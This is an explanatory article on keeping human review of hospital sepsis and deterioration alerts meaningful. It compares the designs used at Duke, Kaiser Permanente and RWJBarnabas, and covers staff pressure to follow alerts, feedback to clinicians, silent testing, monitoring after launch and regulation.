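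Randomised trials of new alerts rarely help show whether cutting or redesigning alerts restores attention, because they usually don't account for the alerts clinicians already receive. Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System*, reviewed 106 trials of decision support built into EHRs, 96 of which tested alerts. Only six trials reported whether the hospital had other decision support tools. Fourteen measured alert fatigue or asked users about it, and three reported monitoring the tool's performance over time. When a new alert fails in one of these trials, readers usually can't tell whether the alert was poor or clinicians were already dismissing many others.

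## How can human review of algorithmic warnings be kept meaningful?

Cutting alerts still leaves a busy clinician to judge the ones that remain. Some hospitals have instead changed who judges the warnings and how many each person has to judge. A doctor who clicks "acknowledge" on every sepsis warning reviews them only in name. For review to be meaningful, four conditions probably have to hold:

- The reviewer has time to look into the warning.
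- The reviewer has information that the model lacks.
- The reviewer can disagree without penalty.
- The reviewer learns how the case turned out.

Reviewers need enough time to assess each warning, or they will guess. They also need information beyond the model's inputs. Without it, they might catch a mistyped temperature but will often have little else to add. They need to be able to disagree without risk to themselves, because otherwise it is safest for them to agree with every warning. They also need to hear what happened to the patient, or they can't learn which warnings to trust and may end up trusting all of them or none.

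A pop-up on the hip patient's chart does poorly by this standard. Her doctor can examine her, which the software can't, but the doctor may have only a few seconds to consider the alert and will rarely learn whether dismissing it was a mistake.

Bedside staff seem to know things that the record doesn't show. In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on four Mayo Clinic wards rated their worry about each patient on a five-point scale at the start of every shift, and again if it changed. Their worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours. But only 169 such events occurred in 31,159 patient-shifts, so a nurse's worry, like a model's warning, can easily be a false alarm.

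Models can also pick up some of this knowledge. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial that randomised 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use or not use a warning system built on nurses' documentation. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient probably check on them and write notes more often, which a model can detect. As models get better at this, a reviewer can add less from the chart alone.

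### Duke: a nurse screens and calls

Duke University Hospital's earlier automated warnings about deteriorating patients had caused alarm fatigue without improving outcomes. When the hospital launched Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018, it sent the new system's warnings to its rapid response nurses, who help when patients anywhere in the hospital suddenly get worse.

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes a hospital's sepsis warning system. Every five minutes, software checks which patients meet the hospital's sepsis criteria. Every hour, a deep learning model estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis. The nurse on duty carries a tablet that shows patients who meet the criteria on black cards and those at high risk on red ones. The nurse reads each of these patients'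 charts and phones the emergency physician in charge.

The physician then dismisses the warning, keeps the patient under watch or starts treatment. Patients go on the treatment list only if the physician agrees. For patients on the list, the nurse tracks whether cultures, antibiotics and other recommended steps are done within the three- and six-hour limits, and calls the bedside nurse if something is late.

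Duke chose the alert threshold partly by how many alerts one nurse could handle, which it estimated at up to four high-risk alerts an hour. The department had about 200 visits a day, and on an average day before launch, about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and another 7 were at high risk. If each case took ten minutes, the nurses would have to fit three and a half hours of work a day around their other duties.

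Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians a few months after the launch for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020). Four of the 15 had helped to design the system, which may have made their accounts more favorable. The physicians said that a call from a person got their attention in a way that pop-ups did not. But the calls interrupted them, sometimes without telling them anything new. One physician said that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call an hour later. The model uses clinicians' own actions as inputs, so, like ESM v1, it could alert doctors to sepsis they already suspected. Duke later dropped the call for patients whose physician had already ruled out sepsis or begun treatment.

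The nurses were limited mainly by being unable to see the patients. Some waited for more results to appear in the chart before calling, which used up some of the time gained by the early warning. If a physician was resuscitating a patient, reaching them could take another hour or two.

The nurses also deferred to physicians, who had the patient in front of them. "I don't try to argue with them," one nurse said. A Duke physician can therefore easily overrule the model, and a nurse who disagrees can do little except keep the patient on the monitoring list.

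Evidence about results is thin. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *2018 Impact Report* says that compliance with Medicare's three-hour sepsis treatment measure doubled after the launch. The institute's *Sepsis Watch™* project page compares the pilot with the average of the previous two years. In Sendak and colleagues' baseline data, 51% of patients with sepsis already received antibiotics, a lactate test and cultures within three hours. Twice that would exceed 100%, so the doubling must refer to a different measure.

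Better compliance also doesn't show that more patients survived. Sendak and colleagues reported no outcomes but planned a before-and-after study. They decided against randomising patients partly because the few trained nurses would probably have carried their new habits into the comparison group. Building the system took about 8,000 hours of staff time, roughly a year's work for four people, excluding the time of students and other trainees.

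### Kaiser: the ward hears last

At Kaiser Permanente Northern California, remote nurses review warnings before ward clinicians see them. The warnings come from its Advance Alert Monitor, which predicts deterioration of any kind, not just sepsis, up to 12 hours ahead. Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020) report in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* that Kaiser removed the scores from ward clinicians' dashboards and gave them to the remote team, which monitors 21 hospitals day and night.

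When a patient's score crosses the threshold, a remote nurse reads the chart. If the chart supports the warning, the remote nurse contacts a rapid response nurse at the patient's hospital to discuss the case. The hospital nurse assesses the patient and consults the hospitalist, a doctor who specialises in inpatient care. The ward team then agrees on a plan with the patient and family, which may be for intensive care or palliative care. The remote nurse later checks the chart to confirm that the assessment took place.

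The reviewers have plenty of time for each alert. Paulson and colleagues put the volume at about 16,000 alerts a year, or about two a day at each hospital. According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's profile *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), each hospital needs the equivalent of 4.2 full-time response nurses. At 40 hours a week each, that is exactly enough to keep one nurse on duty at all times. The nurses on duty could spend an hour on each of the day's two alerts and still have most of the day to visit other high-risk patients.

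*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) evaluated the rollout at 19 hospitals between 2016 and 2019. Patients crossed the alert threshold in 43,949 of 548,838 hospital stays, or 8%. The hospitals started the programme at different times, so patients who crossed the threshold before their hospital started could serve as a comparison group.

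Kaiser Permanente Division of Research reports that 15.8% of patients in the programme died within 30 days of an alert, compared with 20.4% of patients outside it. Fewer programme patients went to intensive care (17.7% compared with 20.9%), and their stays were shorter. After adjustment, their risk of death was 16% lower (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). AHRQ estimates that this means about 520 fewer deaths a year, with an interval from 209 to 831. AHRQ also describes the programme group as the two pilot hospitals, which must be wrong because the data come from the later rollout.

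This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison at one hospital, because a general improvement in care would have reached hospitals with and without the programme. But nobody randomised patients, and besides changing who read the alerts, Kaiser standardised the response teams and made palliative care available seven days a week. A hospital that bought a similar model without hiring the nurses would have little reason to expect the same result.

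Kaiser's remote nurse sees the chart but not the patient, so the remote review adds judgment but little new information. If the nurse wrongly dismisses a warning, the ward staff never learn of it. Kaiser could estimate how often this happens by having a second nurse review a random sample of dismissed warnings.

Kaiser's response nurses have three hours to act on an alert, which is reasonable because the alerts give up to 12 hours' notice. Three hours would be too slow for many sepsis alerts. At Emory, half of ESM v2's correct warnings came less than 90 minutes before clinicians acted on their own.

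### RWJBarnabas: the alert goes straight to the team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, sends alerts straight to its hospitals' rapid response teams, without a separate screening nurse. It uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes using 31 items from the record. When a patient's score reaches 60, the EHR texts the team with the main reason for the alert. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the group alerts the team rather than the bedside nurse or attending doctor to avoid delays and extra administrative work. In *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker* (Southwick, 2026), the group's chief medical officer says it had to organise the teams so that a full one was available at all hours.

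Human review now happens after the alert is sent, when critical care staff assess the patient and decide whether to act. They can examine the patient, so they have information that neither the model nor a remote nurse has.

An alert doesn't always lead to a formal response. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that among high-risk patients, response team activations rose from 25.3% of hospital stays to 37.5%. More than 60% of stays with a score in the top range still had no activation. Some of these patients were probably already getting the care they needed, and the team may have handled other cases by phone.

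The study, published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026, covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. The in-hospital death rate fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% with it. After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. The raw percentages imply a 24% reduction in the odds, so part of the improvement apparently arose because the patients treated with the system were already less likely to die.

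The remaining benefit is large for the number of extra responses. An 18% reduction in odds would mean about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, while activations rose by about 12 per 100. If the extra activations accounted for the whole reduction, more than one in four of them would have had to prevent a death. Other changes probably contributed, and the researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, EHR alerts and the automatic messages. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the system caused the fall in deaths, although Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, writes that the study did prove this.

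Another hospital used the same index in nearly the opposite way. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, the study of 9,938 patients mentioned earlier, a high score prompted a meeting between nurse and physician. The study counted a response team activation as a bad outcome, along with intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests. The hospital wanted the ward to deal with the problem before anyone had to call the team, whereas RWJBarnabas wanted the team to come sooner. Both approaches could work, but a hospital can't judge them by the same activation count.

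### Where to put the person

The table compares the three designs. A dash means the hospital group's published account gives no figure.

| | Duke | Kaiser | RWJBarnabas |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Response nurse, from the chart | Remote nurse, from the chart | Response team |
| Staffing | One nurse per shift, with other duties | Remote nurses, plus 4.2 full-time response nurses per hospital | Full response team at all hours |
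| Volume | About 21 patients a day in one department | About 2 alerts a day per hospital | – |
| Reported result | Compliance with treatment measure doubled | Deaths within 30 days: 15.8% vs 20.4% | Deaths in hospital: 18.6% vs 23.1% |
| Compared with | Previous two years | Hospitals not yet using the system | Period before the system |

All three had someone other than the clinician already busy with the patient review the warnings first. Kaiser Permanente (2020) says it uses off-site nurses partly to spare bedside staff unnecessary interruptions. Someone still has to deal with the false alarms, and the hospital has to pay for that person's time.

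How early a person should review warnings depends on how many are false. Sending a team to every flagged patient makes sense if the threshold is high and most of those patients are in real danger. With ESM v2 at Michigan's settings, about 163 of every 1,000 patients would get an unnecessary visit, so it would be worth having a nurse check charts first and dismiss the obvious false alarms, though the nurse will sometimes dismiss a real case.

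Duke has since chosen a more automatic design for its newer tool, which covers general deterioration. The tool has been live since May 2025 and pages the response team's charge nurse directly, about 8.7 times a day, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. After each page, it sends no more pages about the same patient for six hours.

### When staff feel they can't refuse

Most research on alerts is about clinicians who ignore them. Clinicians can also fail in the opposite way, by obeying a warning they think is wrong.

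*As AI Nurses Reshape Hospital Care, Human Nurses Are Pushing Back* (Associated Press, 2025) describes a case in Nevada in which a hospital computer flagged a new emergency patient for sepsis. The protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid, but the nurse realised that the patient was on dialysis, so the fluid could be dangerous. According to the nurse, a supervisor said to follow the protocol, and the patient got a slower infusion only because a physician stepped in.

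*When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (2023), in the Wall Street Journal, describes a cancer nurse in California who was sure that a patient flagged for sepsis did not have it. The patient had leukaemia, which can also cause an abnormal white cell count. The nurse could override the alert with a doctor's approval but expected to be disciplined if the override proved wrong, so the nurse drew the patient's blood.

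These two nurses' accounts can't show how common the problem is. But both nurses had the sort of information that justifies having a human reviewer, and the protocols made it hard to use. Nurses also have an incentive to obey warnings, because the log shows who refused a correct one, but nobody asks why a patient got an unnecessary blood test after a nurse obeyed a false one.

Physicians can feel this pressure too. When Sepsis Watch began, some emergency physicians told nurses they feared a malpractice suit if they declined to treat a patient who then developed sepsis. One physician pictured the Sepsis Watch staff watching the department from upstairs, but also thought the extra vigilance was partly good.

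In response to feedback from physicians, RWJBarnabas worked with its lawyers on a formal guideline that AI tools add to clinicians' own assessments and do not replace them. This could help a doctor who has to defend a decision, but it won't help a nurse much if the sepsis protocol still requires starting fluids before questioning the alert.

A better protection is to require staff to look at the patient without requiring a particular treatment. Kaiser checks whether the response nurse assessed the patient and recorded the result within three hours, which happens for more than 90% of alerts. If the nurse examines the hip patient, finds that pain is causing her fast pulse and records this, the nurse has complied fully.

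The measures a hospital tracks can have the same effect. Duke's weekly reports tracked treatment times only for patients whom a physician had agreed to treat for sepsis, so physicians could decline without lowering the department's score. Declining wrongly did not lower it either, so the hospital also needs to check what happened to patients whose warnings physicians dismissed.

### Finding out how the case ended

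Feedback is the condition hospitals seem to neglect most. The Duke nurses received data on the programme's results, and their trust grew as they saw predictions come true. The emergency physicians trusted the model less, and several asked to hear about cases the model had caught after they had missed them. One already knew of at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch.

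If reviewers hear only about the model's successes, they will come to trust it too much. A fair report to the hip patient's doctor would include warnings the doctor dismissed, both rightly and wrongly, and sepsis cases for which no warning came.

Sendak and colleagues found that statistics persuaded managers, while frontline clinicians cared more about individual patients. Duke therefore developed reports on single cases to send to the doctors and nurses involved.

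Writing such reports by hand takes a lot of work, because checking one patient's care against Medicare's sepsis measure takes 63 steps. *Leveraging AI to Enhance How Physicians Approach Sepsis Care* (UC San Diego Health, 2026) describes how the team behind COMPOSER has tried to automate it. A large language model now reads the chart in seconds, often while the patient is still in hospital. Leaders in the emergency department review the result and pass it to the treating clinicians, with advice if they missed a step.

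One of the researchers says compliance with the measure has improved as a result. Three of the researchers founded a company that received funding for the study, so an outside test would be useful. More importantly, this feedback measures whether doctors followed Medicare's steps, which may not be right for every patient. A doctor who sensibly gave a dialysis patient less fluid might get a message recommending more. If doctors read such messages as criticism, faster feedback could make it harder for them to disagree.

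### Testing before anyone sees an alert

Hospitals need to test a model before relying on clinicians to review its warnings, because even a good reviewer can't make up for a model that is wrong for the hospital. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without checking them on their own patients, though national figures suggest that many hospitals do some checking. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 65% of hospitals in a 2023 survey said they used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated their models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to evaluate their models, so the hospitals that can least afford to respond to false alarms may also be the least likely to know how many to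 expect.

These figures don't show how good the evaluations were. A hospital that calculated an AUROC once from old records would count the same as one that ran a model silently for months.

Duke ran Sepsis Watch silently for three months. To check the threshold, clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases. They waited 72 hours before reviewing each one, by which time the chart would usually show whether the patient had become septic. Only these leaders could see current patients' scores, so Duke told them to contact the treating team if a patient needed immediate help. Any hospital that lets staff see scores during a silent trial needs a similar rule.

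Running an algorithm in silent mode gives a hospital information that a published accuracy study can't. The hospital can count how many warnings a reviewer would get in the busiest hour, which matters more for staffing than the daily average. It can also find technical faults. Duke, for example, used this period to correct for changes in how its record system formatted data.

In February 2023, a committee at RWJBarnabas began checking how often the Deterioration Index fired at the flagship hospital and for whom, and adjusted it because it was too sensitive. A pilot started there in May, followed by three more hospitals with differently staffed response teams, and the whole group went live in March 2024. Trying different kinds of team was sensible because the team is as much a part of the system as the score.

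A model that works where it was developed still needs to be tested elsewhere. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Duke's model in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. However, silent testing can't show whether staff will respond well or whether patients will benefit.

### Watching a model after launch

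A model can fail after launch without anyone changing it, as ESM v1 did when Covid-19 more than doubled the share of patients with alerts. Duke built two monitoring pages for Sepsis Watch. One shows whether data are arriving from the EHR. The other shows daily and weekly counts and averages for the model's inputs and scores, so staff can notice if, say, lactate results disappear.

Sepsis Watch was available 99.34% of the time during its six-month pilot, with about 29 hours of interruptions. The application was down once for planned maintenance and twice for other reasons, and it once stopped receiving new data. A loss of new data is the most dangerous of these faults because the screen can look normal while the scores are out of date, and a nurse may be reassured by the absence of a red card.

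Measuring accuracy is harder after launch than before it. Suppose the hip patient gets a warning, her doctor treats the urinary infection early and her organs never fail. Her record would show a warning but no sepsis, just as it would after a false alarm. The model will therefore look less accurate as clinicians respond better to its warnings. If Duke then retrained the model on her record, the model would learn to give similar patients lower scores. Sendak and colleagues describe this feedback loop as an unsolved problem.

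One partial solution is to keep a second model running silently for comparison, as the four health systems did with ESM v1 after they switched to ESM v2. The comparison can show when the live model has become worse than the one it replaced, though it isn't perfectly fair, because only the live model's alerts can change what doctors do.

Someone also needs the authority to switch a model off. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts within weeks of its first Covid-19 patients, after nurses complained. It would be safer to decide in advance how many alerts per nurse, or how low a PPV, will trigger a review, so that the decision doesn't depend on who complains. The hospital also has to tell staff when the alerts are off, or they may keep relying on them.

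### What the rules ask of the reviewer

US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. In its 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026 and relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation. The revision could not remove the condition about independent review because it is in the statute.

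Sepsis Watch shows how hard that condition is to apply. Before the launch, Duke worked with regulatory officials to make sure the system counted as decision support and not as a diagnostic device. The system's designers had traded some ability to explain the scores for accuracy. Emergency physicians sometimes asked the nurses why a patient was at high risk, and the nurses couldn't say. The physicians could therefore review the patient independently, but not the basis for the score.

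Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required developers of certified EHRs to give users information about the predictive models they supply, such as the models' inputs, their intended use and how the developer tested them. This can help a hospital committee choose a model, but few nurses will read it during a shift. In December 2025, the government proposed dropping the requirement, so hospitals would be unwise to depend on it.

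The European Union's AI Act comes closest to meeting the four conditions. People overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output. Organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules cover the freedom to disagree fairly well, but they don't specify how much time a nurse should have for each warning or require anyone to tell the nurse what happened to the patient.

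These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The later date is meant for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, so it would ordinarily apply to a sepsis model regulated as a medical device.
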